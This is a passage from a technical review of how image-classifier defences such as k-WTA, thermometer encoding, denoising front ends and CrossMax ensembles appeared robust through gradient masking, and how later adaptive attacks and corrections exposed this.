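Xiao and colleagues knew that a black-box attack beating a white-box one is a sign of masking, and they checked for it. They used transfer from an independently trained copy of the target as the strongest black-box attack. This left the adversarially trained k-WTA network with 67.2% accuracy, well above the white-box figure, so they concluded that the sign was absent. Their own results for the k-WTA network with ordinary training show that this test was weak. Transfer from a copy left 71.2% accuracy, while transfer from an ordinary ReLU network was a stronger attack and left 61.2%.

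They also plotted the loss around test images and found a spiky surface for k-WTA and a smooth one for ReLU. They attributed the network's robustness to the spikes. The spikes explain why gradient-based attacks do badly, but one would also expect those attacks to do badly on a network with many adversarial examples and no useful gradients.

### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues included k-WTA among their thirteen defences because it masks gradients deliberately. If it worked, it would contradict the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. They found several faults in the first evaluation:

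- It included no attack that queries the network directly for scores or decisions. This was their main concern, because the design assumes that gradient-based attacks are always the strongest.
- Its black-box test relied on transfer. They wrote that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot usually disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. Both k-WTA claims were at or below that level.
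- It had no plot of accuracy against ε, which might have revealed masking.
- The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks minimised the Euclidean size of the change, although the evaluation limited the largest change to any pixel.
- The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and were not repeated from new starting points, which can lower accuracy by 10 points or more.

They then attacked the released ResNet-18 models with γ = 0.1 at ε = 8/255, first using ordinary PGD with 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

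To see why, they moved an image along a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct logit and the next highest. The plot covered changes of up to 0.1% of the pixel range, about a thirtieth of the permitted 8/255. Even over this distance, the gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a different level, stayed constant again and jumped back. The gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau, but a PGD step of ordinary size crosses many plateaus.

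Their final attack averaged over a region wide enough to contain many plateaus. At each step it drew M = 20,000 random perturbations, in pairs of opposite sign, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 8/255. The paper prints the estimate as

$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\left[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\right]$$

where L is the cross-entropy loss. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The claims had been 13.1% and 50.0% (the later figure of 50.7% is in the table above).

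The formula averages gradients, but the text describes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from finite differences. The two estimates can differ when the function has jumps. Suppose the loss has slope −1 between jumps and jumps up by 0.05 after every 0.01 of distance. The average gradient is −1, yet over a distance of 0.1 the loss rises by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Only a finite difference would detect this rise. It is unclear which estimate produced the published result, but this does not affect the conclusion because the images fool the real network either way.

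The attack uses 2 million perturbed copies of each image, 400 times the number of queries that Square Attack makes in AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that needing more computation to attack a network does not make it more robust, though a defender could call this a form of protection, close to the original aim of making adversarial examples hard to find. They wrote that if finding an adversarial example takes one second on one network and ten on another, the second network is no more robust. By that standard, the 13- and 50-point gains were not gains in robustness.

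### An attacker without the weights

Even if k-WTA fails against an attacker who has the weights, it might still help against one who does not. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a study of nine defences. The attacker never sees the network's weights or scores, but labels training images with the network's predictions, trains a small convolutional network on them, and uses adversarial examples made against this copy to attack the original. None of the networks had adversarial training.

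They varied how much of the CIFAR-10 training set the attacker had. The table gives accuracy under untargeted PGD with momentum, their most effective attack on the undefended ResNet-56. The k-WTA figures are the undefended network's accuracy plus the published differences.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Undefended network | k-WTA network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% | −1.8 |
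| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% | −25.8 |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% | −24.1 |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% | −24.3 |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% | −12.4 |

The k-WTA network did worse in every row. Mahmood and colleagues attributed its slightly worse performance on CIFAR-10 to lower accuracy on unaltered images, which they traced to differences between the two software libraries they used. But that accuracy was only 5.3 points lower, which is unlikely to explain differences of 24 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the difference under the same attack was smaller (−4.8 points with all the training data).

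They also tried a weaker attacker, who trains the surrogate on the original labels without querying the network. On CIFAR-10, k-WTA scored 0.1 points higher than the undefended network under PGD with momentum and 7.0 points higher under FGSM. Xiao and colleagues had measured a 43.7-point advantage with VGG19 as the surrogate. The two studies used different networks and attack settings, but the contrast suggests that most of the earlier advantage depended on the choice of surrogate.

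These tests count against the idea that k-WTA gives useful protection when the weights are secret. They do not show that k-WTA has no robustness, because transfer attacks miss many adversarial examples.

### Two earlier layers with the same fault

Athalye and colleagues had broken two comparable components in 2018. One was **stochastic activation pruning** (SAP), which randomly drops neurons and scales up the remaining activations to compensate. They classed it as an example of stochastic gradients. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step, using one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and corrected a division by numbers close to zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image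 in all ten random draws. They attacked their own re-implementation of SAP, so the 0% is weaker evidence than a result on the designers' own network would be.

**Thermometer encoding** is closer to k-WTA, since it is deterministic and jumps at fixed thresholds. Its original evaluation contained a warning sign that the k-WTA evaluation lacked. Adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, although the white-box attack had left 80%. For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at each threshold k/l, where l is the number of levels, with the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which has a usable slope above the threshold. The table puts their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031 beside those for k-WTA at 8/255:

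| Component | Training | Claimed | After the stronger attack | Same training without the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | Ordinary | 13.1% | 0% | 0.0% |
| k-WTA | Adversarial | 50.0% | 0.16% | 43.6% |
| Thermometer encoding | Ordinary | 50% | 0% | about 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | Adversarial | 80% | 30% | 47% |

### How a masking layer spoils adversarial training

With ordinary training, the two components did no measurable harm, because a standard network has no robustness to lose at these limits. With adversarial training, thermometer encoding reduced robustness by about 17 points and k-WTA by about 43, compared with the same recipe without them. Both figures are estimates, since stronger attacks would probably lower the comparison networks' robustness by a few points.

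The likely cause is the weak attack used in training, as Athalye and colleagues concluded for thermometer encoding. Xiao and colleagues trained with eight steps of PGD. The k-WTA activation disables this attack, because the steps follow the slope of one plateau after another and end at more or less arbitrary points within the perturbation limit. Training then lowers the loss at those points, but not necessarily elsewhere.

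Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 9.4 points for the ReLU network and 10.4 points for the k-WTA network. It raised measured robustness by more than 40 points for the ReLU network, but by only 0.16 points for the k-WTA network.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps may themselves create adversarial examples. Where a ReLU network would be confidently correct, large fluctuations in the logits could push a few points over to the wrong class. The published results cannot separate this effect from that of the weak training attack. Training a k-WTA network against the averaged attack would help separate them, but eight steps with 20,000 samples each would take 160,000 passes through the network for every training image, compared with eight for ordinary PGD.

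PixelDefend, which purifies an image before classification, fits the first explanation. Athalye and colleagues found that adding it to an adversarially trained classifier made the classifier no more robust, but they did not report any loss. k-WTA and thermometer encoding interfere with the attack used in training because they are part of the network at that stage, while PixelDefend only cleans the input of an already trained classifier.

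## A differentiable denoising front end that resists AutoAttack

Saturated sigmoids have flat regions, adaptive solvers change step size and k-WTA has jumps, so each has a visible feature that could explain why gradients fail. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced strong gradient masking without any such feature. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained it briefly. The combined network kept most of its accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks but had almost no true robustness. They did not propose it as a defence. In the version published in 2025, they describe their main goal as exposing weaknesses in AutoAttack.

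### The front end and its training

The front end is DnCNN, an existing image-denoising network. It is a stack of convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation layers (which keep the values in each layer within a standard range), with a skip connection that adds the input image x to the stack's output r(x). The classifier h therefore receives f(x) = x + r(x), an image very close to the original. Boytsov and colleagues used ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, a WideResNet-28-10 (on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only) and a vision transformer (ViT) as classifiers.

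They then ran adversarial training with PGD on the combined network but updated only the front end's weights, keeping the classifier's weights and batch normalisation statistics frozen. The learning rate was around 10⁻⁶, and training lasted at most one epoch (one pass through the training images), whereas conventional adversarial training on CIFAR takes dozens.

None of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described seems to apply here. Every layer is as differentiable as those in an ordinary ResNet, the single model has no random parts, and it has no loop. Skip connections are a standard way to help gradients flow through deep networks, as the chain rule shows:

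$$\nabla_x h(f(x)) = \left(I + J_r(x)\right)^{\top} \nabla_z h(z)\big|_{z=f(x)}$$

J_r is the matrix of derivatives of the stack's output with respect to the image. The identity matrix I passes the classifier's gradient back to the image unchanged, so any masking must come from the J_r term or from the point where the classifier's gradient is taken.

PGD through both the DnCNN front end and the classifier fails, but an attack that ignores the denoiser succeeds. The opposite happened with the earlier denoising defence that Uesato and colleagues broke, where the attack failed only when it ignored the denoiser.

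### Results for a single model

Boytsov and colleagues tested each model on 500 randomly chosen images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 200 for ImageNet, at the usual limits of 8/255 and 4/255. They ran these attacks:

- Standard PGD, with 50 steps and five restarts.
- APGD and targeted FAB from AutoAttack.
- Square Attack.
- PGD with finite differences, with ten steps and no further restarts. To save queries, it changed pixels in groups of five on CIFAR and in groups of five 8 × 8 squares on ImageNet.
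- PGD with BPDA, with ten steps and five restarts. It treated the front end as the identity and used the classifier's gradient at the current image.

The table gives results for classifiers that had only ordinary training before the front end was added. The ± figures are 99% confidence intervals, and there is no interval where the attack succeeded on every image.

| Dataset and classifier | Unaltered images | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
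|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91±3% | 88±4% | 75±5% | 1±1% | 5±2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97±2% | 96±2% | 85±4% | 1±2% | 10±3% | 0±1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68±5% | 65±5% | 48±6% | 2±1% | 4±2% | 0±1% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 84±5% | 80±5% | 59±6% | 3±2% | 8±4% | 1±1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70±8% | 68±9% | 28±8% | 2±3% | 23±8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 82±8% | 79±8% | 48±9% | 21±8% | 62±9% | 0% |

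Across all 14 combinations of dataset and classifier, standard PGD lowered accuracy by at most 10 points, while BPDA reduced it to 3% or less with a fifth as many steps. APGD and FAB lowered accuracy more than PGD did, but still left it between 26% and 85%.

The black-box attacks exposed the masking on a single model. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 5% or less on all ten CIFAR networks, so the full AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, would have left accuracy no higher.

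Finite-difference PGD was less reliable. It left the ImageNet ViT with 62% accuracy with the front end and 60% without it, although ordinary PGD reduced the network without the front end to 0%. The 62% figure alone could therefore be mistaken for robustness. Square Attack left 21% with the front end and 18% without it. The front end barely affected the attacks that use only outputs, yet it raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 79%. Running a black-box attack on both the old and the new network shows this pattern even when the attack is weak.

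### What causes the masking

Boytsov and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that the front end masks gradients. First, as ε increased, networks with front ends lost accuracy much more slowly than conventionally trained robust networks and did not reach zero even at ε = 1, the full pixel range. Second, black-box attacks were stronger than gradient-based ones against networks with front ends. On three adversarially trained ResNets without front ends, finite-difference PGD was the weaker attack, leaving 53%, 62% and 65% accuracy on 2,000 images where standard PGD left 42%, 53% and 52%. Third, attacks that bypass the front end worked.

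They also checked whether numerical errors were to blame, as they had been in the saturated networks. They recorded the gradients during 50 steps of PGD on 500 images per dataset, with a ResNet-152 as the classifier. No gradient was infinite or undefined. Between 10% and 30% of the values had magnitudes below 0.01, with or without the front end. The only difference was that the values at both ends of the distribution were more extreme with the front end, by one or two orders of magnitude.

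These checks make vanishing gradients and rounding unlikely causes, but they don't explain how a front end that hardly changes the image can mislead PGD. Because of the skip connection, the combined network's gradient would be close to the classifier's own if J_r were close to zero, and PGD works well on the classifier. The stack's output is therefore probably small but very sensitive to changes in the image.

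A one-pixel example shows how this could happen. Suppose the front end adds r(x) = 0.001 sin(10,000x) to a pixel x. This changes the pixel by at most 0.001, about a thirtieth of the 8/255 limit, but the front end's slope is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative about 47% of the time. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so it would step in the wrong direction almost half the time. A finite difference that moves the pixel by 8/255 each way gives a slope between 0.97 and 1.03, and BPDA assumes a slope of exactly 1, so both would lead the attack in the right direction. The extreme gradient values that Boytsov and colleagues recorded are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

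The training procedure may explain why the front end learns this behaviour. With the classifier frozen, the front end can reduce the adversarial training loss by removing the perturbation, which is hard, or by making PGD produce harmless perturbations, which might take only a few very small weight updates. Tramèr and colleagues had found that networks trained against a one-step attack learn to mask gradients, but this front end was trained against PGD, which researchers usually consider strong enough to prevent masking.

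The 2024 version of the paper does not test either explanation. It does not report the angle between the combined network's gradient and the classifier's, or how the masking changes with a larger learning rate or longer training. Boytsov and colleagues say the procedure produced masking on every dataset and classifier they tried. The only comparable case they found in earlier work was training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about individual training images. This training made a convolutional network appear more resistant to PGD, but only on MNIST and at low accuracy.

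### Choosing one of three models at random

Square Attack had exposed the single models, so Boytsov and colleagues added randomness. They trained three models of the same type and picked one at random every time the attacker asked for a prediction or a gradient. They call this a randomised ensemble. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the front end and the random choice had these separate and combined effects:

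| Model | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0% | 1±0% | not run |
| One classifier with front end | 88±4% | 1±1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three classifiers | 2±2% | 76±5% | not run |
| Random choice of three, each with front end | 89±4% | 74±5% | 3±2% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack. The random choice does the opposite, so together they resist both attacks.

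Square Attack fails because it compares old and new scores that may come from different models. Suppose the three models give an image margins of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2 between the correct logit and its nearest rival, and a useful patch would lower each margin by 0.1. If the best score so far is 2.0, from the first model, the search keeps the patch only if it draws that model again, a one-in-three chance. If the best score is 3.2, from the third model, the search has a two-in-three chance of keeping a patch that raises every margin by 0.1.

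PGD still works on three ordinary classifiers because they share an architecture, and Boytsov and colleagues found that PGD's adversarial examples fool all three. When the classifiers have front ends, EOT may not help, because the average of three masked gradients doesn't necessarily point in a useful direction.

The ensembles appeared as robust as the best networks of the time. Under APGD with EOT followed by Square Attack, the best ones kept 74±5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54±7% on CIFAR-100 and 63±9% on ImageNet. Boytsov and colleagues cite RobustBench highs of 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%, the first two from models trained with extra data. BPDA reduced these ensembles' accuracy to 5% or less.

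The ImageNet results suggest that the members of an ensemble need not differ much. Without front ends, accuracy under Square Attack was 2% for both a single ResNet-18 and a random choice among three, as would happen if all three had the same weights. With front ends, it was 2% for the single model and 48% for the ensemble. If the classifiers were identical, small differences between the front ends were enough to disrupt the attack's search.

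### Adversarially trained classifiers

Boytsov and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with classifiers already adversarially trained at limits of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. They attacked at 8/255 and applied the attacks in sequence, so each column of the table except the last includes the attacks before it. The last column gives results for the adaptive attack, which runs APGD on the classifier without its front end and passes the resulting images to the complete model.

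| Training limit | Model | Unaltered images | Gradient-based attacks | With Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0±4.3% | 15.2±3.2% |
| 2/255 | Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8±2.5% | 18.2±3.6% |
| 4/255 | Single | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4±4.4% | 32.6±4.1% |
| 4/255 | Random choice of three | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0±2.8% | 35.6±4.3% |
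| 8/255 | Single | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8±4.3% | 43.6±4.4% |
| 8/255 | Random choice of three | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2±3.5% | 45.2±4.4% |

The largest error is in the second row, where accuracy was measured at 90.8% but was only 18.2% under the adaptive attack, a gap of about 73 points. The paper describes its intervals as 99%, but those in this table are closer to 95%. For 90.8% on 500 images, the usual formula gives ±2.5 points at 95% and ±3.3 at 99%, both far smaller than the gap.

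Adversarial training strengthened the masking. APGD and FAB lowered accuracy by 12 points or more on CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary training, but all the gradient-based attacks together lowered it by less than 3 points on the adversarially trained ones. Square Attack also became weaker, probably because a classifier with some real robustness has fewer adversarial examples for a random search to find.

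The adaptive attack may itself overstate robustness because its gradients come from the classifier alone. The ensembles kept 1.6 to 3.0 points more accuracy than the single models under this attack, but with 500 images these differences are too small to show that the random choice adds true robustness.

### How far the result counts against AutoAttack

The 90.8% figure comes from a use of AutoAttack that its developers advise against. RobustBench excludes models with random forward passes, and the AutoAttack package warns users when it detects one. Boytsov and colleagues describe the warning as easy to miss and say that they had themselves applied AutoAttack to a randomised defence without knowing that the attack could fail. A model can also be random by accident. If it is left in training mode in the PyTorch software library, it keeps dropping neurons at random and behaves much like a randomised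 ensemble.

Following the warning would not have solved the problem. The package recommends its version for randomised models, which consists only of APGD with EOT. On the ensemble trained at 2/255, APGD with EOT left accuracy at 92.4%, slightly above the 90.8% that Boytsov and colleagues obtained by adding Square Attack. Users also had some reason to trust the randomised version, because Croce and Hein had included randomised defences in their 2020 evaluation and measured lower accuracy than published for every one they checked.

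AutoAttack works on randomised ensembles whose gradients are not masked. Boytsov and colleagues tested this with ensembles of three different architectures (a ResNet-152, a WideResNet-28-10 and a ViT), trained adversarially and without front ends. PGD on the individual models left average accuracies of 30%, 47% and 52% for the three training limits. PGD without EOT did poorly against a random choice among the models because their architectures differed, leaving 64%, 67% and 64%. AutoAttack left 29%, 42% and 47%, slightly below the averages for the individual models. Its failure on the other ensembles therefore depended on masked gradients as well as randomness.

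Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) argue that researchers often evaluate randomised classifiers with unsuitable attacks and so overestimate their robustness. One of their examples is Barrage of Random Transforms, a defence with impressive reported results on ImageNet that other researchers broke three years later.

The single models with adversarially trained classifiers are a fairer test of AutoAttack because they appear to meet all three of RobustBench's conditions. The full standard AutoAttack still overstated their accuracy by at least 26, 24 and 17 points. These results are also more worrying for architecture claims. The front end barely changes the image, so the classifier without it should have a robust accuracy close to the 43.6% in the fifth row. A paper comparing that classifier with and without the front end could therefore report a gain of about 17 points under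 AutoAttack with no real improvement.

AutoAttack would still have given a warning. At a training limit of 8/255, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 60.8%, and a drop of this kind triggers one of the package's automatic checks. To notice the problem, a reader would need to see the accuracy after each attack, not only the final 60.8%.

The adaptive attack was easy to build because the front end is close to the identity function, so the attacker could leave it out. By contrast, a new input stem or pooling layer changes the size and content of its input, so an attacker who suspects it of masking gradients must first find a differentiable approximation of it.

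## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: multi-resolution inputs and a new aggregation layer

Boytsov and colleagues trained their front end to expose a weakness in AutoAttack. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a method meant as a real defence. It also relies on randomness and an ensemble, but puts both inside a single network. They reported robust accuracy close to the top of the RobustBench list on CIFAR-10 and above the top entry on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. An adaptive attack later removed most of that accuracy, although its first version exceeded the perturbation limit and had to be corrected.

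### A stacked input and a classifier on every layer

The first change is a multi-resolution input. The network copies a 32 × 32 image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, scales the copies back to 32 × 32 and stacks them as 12 colour channels instead of 3. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object. The backbone is a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, in which they replaced only the first convolution, to accept 12 channels, and the final layer.

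Ensemble Everything Everywhere then fine-tuned the network briefly on unaltered images, and the learning rate had to be small, about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Larger rates could give equally good accuracy on unaltered images but much less measured robustness, and the robustness peaked early in training and then declined. Boytsov and colleagues also obtained their masking front end with brief training at a very low learning rate, though this resemblance alone doesn't show that the cause is the same.

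The second change adds classifiers inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze the backbone and trained a linear layer on the output of each intermediate layer to predict the class. When they attacked the final classifier at ε = 8/255, only the last few of these predictions changed much. For example, an image altered so that the last layer classified it as a car was still classified as a dog at earlier layers. Attacks on an early, middle or late layer mostly fooled the layers near it. They concluded that combining the layers would force an attacker to fool all of them at once.

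That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment, because each attack was built to fool one layer and was not optimized to disturb the others. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can raise the loss of every layer together. This approach can also work well against separate networks. In another experiment, they trained ten ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and averaged the models' logits, and the ensemble's robust accuracy at 8/255 was about 0%.

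### How CrossMax combines the predictions

The third change is the rule that combines the layers' predictions, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call CrossMax. Averaging lets one badly fooled predictor outvote the rest if its logit is large enough. CrossMax tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's largest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the largest result any predictor gave that class.
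3. Take the median for each class across the predictors, or the k-th highest value when the predictors are layers of one network.

Suppose that three layers classify a picture of a dog and an attacker has pushed the last one hard towards "car". The logits below are in the order dog, cat, car:

| Predictor | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4, 1, 2 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −1, −2 |
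| Middle layer | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| Last layer | 3, 2, 15 | −12, −13, 0 | −12, −11, 0 |
| Combined | Mean: 4, 2, 6 | | Median: 0, −1, −2 |

The mean gives "car" and CrossMax gives "dog". The last layer's logit of 15 no longer dominates, because step 1 turns it into 0.

The same rule makes the gradient hard to use. If a is the value of a predictor for class c after step 1, and the superscript gives its rank among the predictors, the combined score is

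$$Y_c = a_c^{(k)} - a_c^{(1)}$$

With three predictors the median is the second highest value, so k = 2. No score can exceed 0, and a class that at least k predictors rank first scores exactly 0. In the example, the early and middle layers both rank "dog" first. Small changes to the image leave the "dog" score at 0, so its derivative is zero and gives an attack no information about how to lower the score.

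The scores of the wrong classes do have gradients, but these can point the wrong way. The score for "cat" is the early layer's value minus the middle layer's, −3 − (−2) = −1. If the attacker raises the middle layer's logit for "cat" from 3 to 3.5, the combined score for "cat" falls to −1.5. An attack that follows the gradient to raise the "cat" score therefore lowers the middle layer's "cat" logit, although that layer was the closest to predicting "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted something like this. They compared the rule to an auction in which the second-highest bid sets the price, and described a cat-and-mouse game in which the predictor that determines the score keeps changing as the attacker tries to raise it.

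The apparent benefit also depends on the order of the subtractions. At ε = 4/255, the combination had 4% robust accuracy without the subtractions, 22% with both in the order above, and 0% with both in the reverse order.

Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, tested the rule without the other two changes. He trained ten models, combined them with CrossMax and as a standard ensemble, ran PGD on each combination and then tested both on the resulting images:

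| PGD ran on | CrossMax accuracy | Standard ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax ensemble | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the images that PGD found by following CrossMax's gradients also failed to fool the standard ensemble, which has no defence. PGD had found almost no adversarial examples for these weights, though the second row shows that there were many. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had attacked their own ten-model ensemble with APGD and found much lower accuracy than 77.8%. Jordan thinks the stronger attack partly overcame the masking. Jordan's models were separately trained networks, so his result does not measure the complete defence, but it shows that CrossMax alone can produce a gain of more than 75 points under PGD through gradient masking.

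### The claimed accuracies

For their main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's version for randomised models at ε = 8/255, which runs APGD with cross-entropy and then with DLR. They also trained some networks "lightly" on adversarial examples from FGSM, a one-step attack. Their strongest model combined three self-ensembles, each made from the layers of one network, again using CrossMax.

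| Dataset | Model | Training | Unaltered images | Reported robust accuracy | After both APGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Stacked input only | Ordinary | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-ensemble | Ordinary | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles | Ordinary | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles | Adversarial | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |
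| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles | Ordinary | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles | Adversarial | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |

The best models on the leaderboard at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The new defence reportedly beat them by about 4 and 9 points respectively with adversarial training, and by 5 points on CIFAR-100 without it. Fort wrote in the post *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* that it reduced computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

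The reported accuracy is probably what the network scores when it classifies the finished attack images again with fresh noise. The last column is probably AutoAttack's running count, in which one wrong answer during the search is enough to lose an image. This count can be harsh on a randomised network, because an image that the network classifies correctly on nine noise draws in ten will usually fail at some point in a long search. The leaderboard's figures come from this stricter count. By that count, the CIFAR-10 model is one point below the record, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 model is 5 points below the CIFAR-100 record, and the adversarially trained one is 0.4 points above it. RobustBench would not have accepted any of them, since its rules exclude random forward passes.

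The sample sizes were also small. The CIFAR-10 results for the three self-ensembles come from 128 test images, which gives a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, about as large as the claimed improvement over the previous record. The CIFAR-100 results come from 512 images.

### Readable attack images as evidence

This defence was more persuasive than most because attacks on it changed images in ways people could recognise. Following the gradients of an ordinary classifier fills an image with what looks like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey square and took 400 gradient steps towards a CIFAR-100 class, they got recognisable pictures of that class. They also attacked photographs, allowing changes of up to 128/255. One attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it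 green and adding spikes.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" proposes an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. Attacks on the paper's model produced images resembling apples and dinosaurs. This is some evidence against gradient masking, because shattered or random gradients should not produce recognisable images. The researchers who later broke the defence described this evidence as perhaps more convincing than the accuracy figures.

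The pictures are weak evidence about small perturbations, however, because the changes that produced them were up to sixteen times the 8/255 limit or had no limit. Gradients can be informative enough to draw an apple over 400 steps and still fail to lead an attack to a nearby image that the network misclassifies.

The readable images can also come from the stacked input itself. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is the sum of the gradients through its four copies. If downsampling averages blocks of pixels, the gradient through the 4 × 4 copy is constant across each 8 × 8 block, so an attack changes broad patches as well as fine detail. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable pictures from ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have almost no robustness, by writing the perturbation as a sum over many resolutions and adding noise and shifts during the search. Those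 pictures were readable because of how the attack was built, and the defence builds the same operations into the network.

They offered one more check against masking. On a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training, replacing the k-th highest value in step 3 with a plain mean cut robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a more severe loss. However, the test replaces only one step of the defence. It keeps the random noise and both subtractions, and it uses the same attack, which may be failing because of them. All the robust accuracies in the experiment are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from 64 images.

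### The adaptive attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the attack that broke k-WTA. The team first plotted the loss surface and found signs of gradient masking, which they traced to the network's randomness and its rule for combining predictions. In the binarisation test, the attack found the planted adversarial example for 60% of the images, far below the required 95%.

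They then built up a stronger attack in stages:

- **Longer search.** PGD with 500 steps, so that the attack does not stop before the loss has settled.
- **A surrogate without CrossMax.** They computed gradients on a copy of the model that averages the predictions instead, and transferred the images to the real model. The copy keeps all of the model's weights. The attack now pushes every layer towards the wrong class, where CrossMax's own gradient would push some of them back.
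- **EOT.** They averaged gradients over many draws of the noise, shifts and colour changes.
- **Further tuning** of the attack.

In the corrected February 2025 version, the full attack reduced robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Croce and Hein had measured 44% on CIFAR-10 for standard adversarial training, so the new architecture had appeared to beat that method by 18 points but trailed it by 33 under the full attack.

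These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so their 95% intervals are roughly 6–19% and 9–22%. Those intervals are far too wide to rank two robust models, but a drop of 34 points or more is well outside sampling error.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported even lower accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attributed these to an error in the attack code, which allowed changes much larger than 8/255. He found the error by reading the code after his own attempts to reproduce the attack gave inconsistent results.

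The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each a complete PGD search. The code clipped the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel with the value 100 could move to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third, although the correct limit would have kept it at 108 or below. Fort measured largest changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255.

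At that size the result is not evidence about robustness, because even a perturbation of 128/255 can turn every image the same grey, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. One of the images Fort published had changed by 83/255, and the damage was plainly visible.

The first author of the attack paper accepted the finding in an email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr called it "an unfortunate mistake" in public two days later. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial examples and checked them with a separate script. This catches errors that the attack code cannot catch in itself, because a script that loads the original and altered images only has to compute

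$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

and run the classifier once more. The check is cheap and conclusive. The opposite error, an attack that stays within the limit but misses adversarial examples, has no comparable test. Most of the evaluations discussed so far overstated robustness. This one understated it, by at least 7 and 13 points if the corrected attack is the baseline.

### What survived the correction

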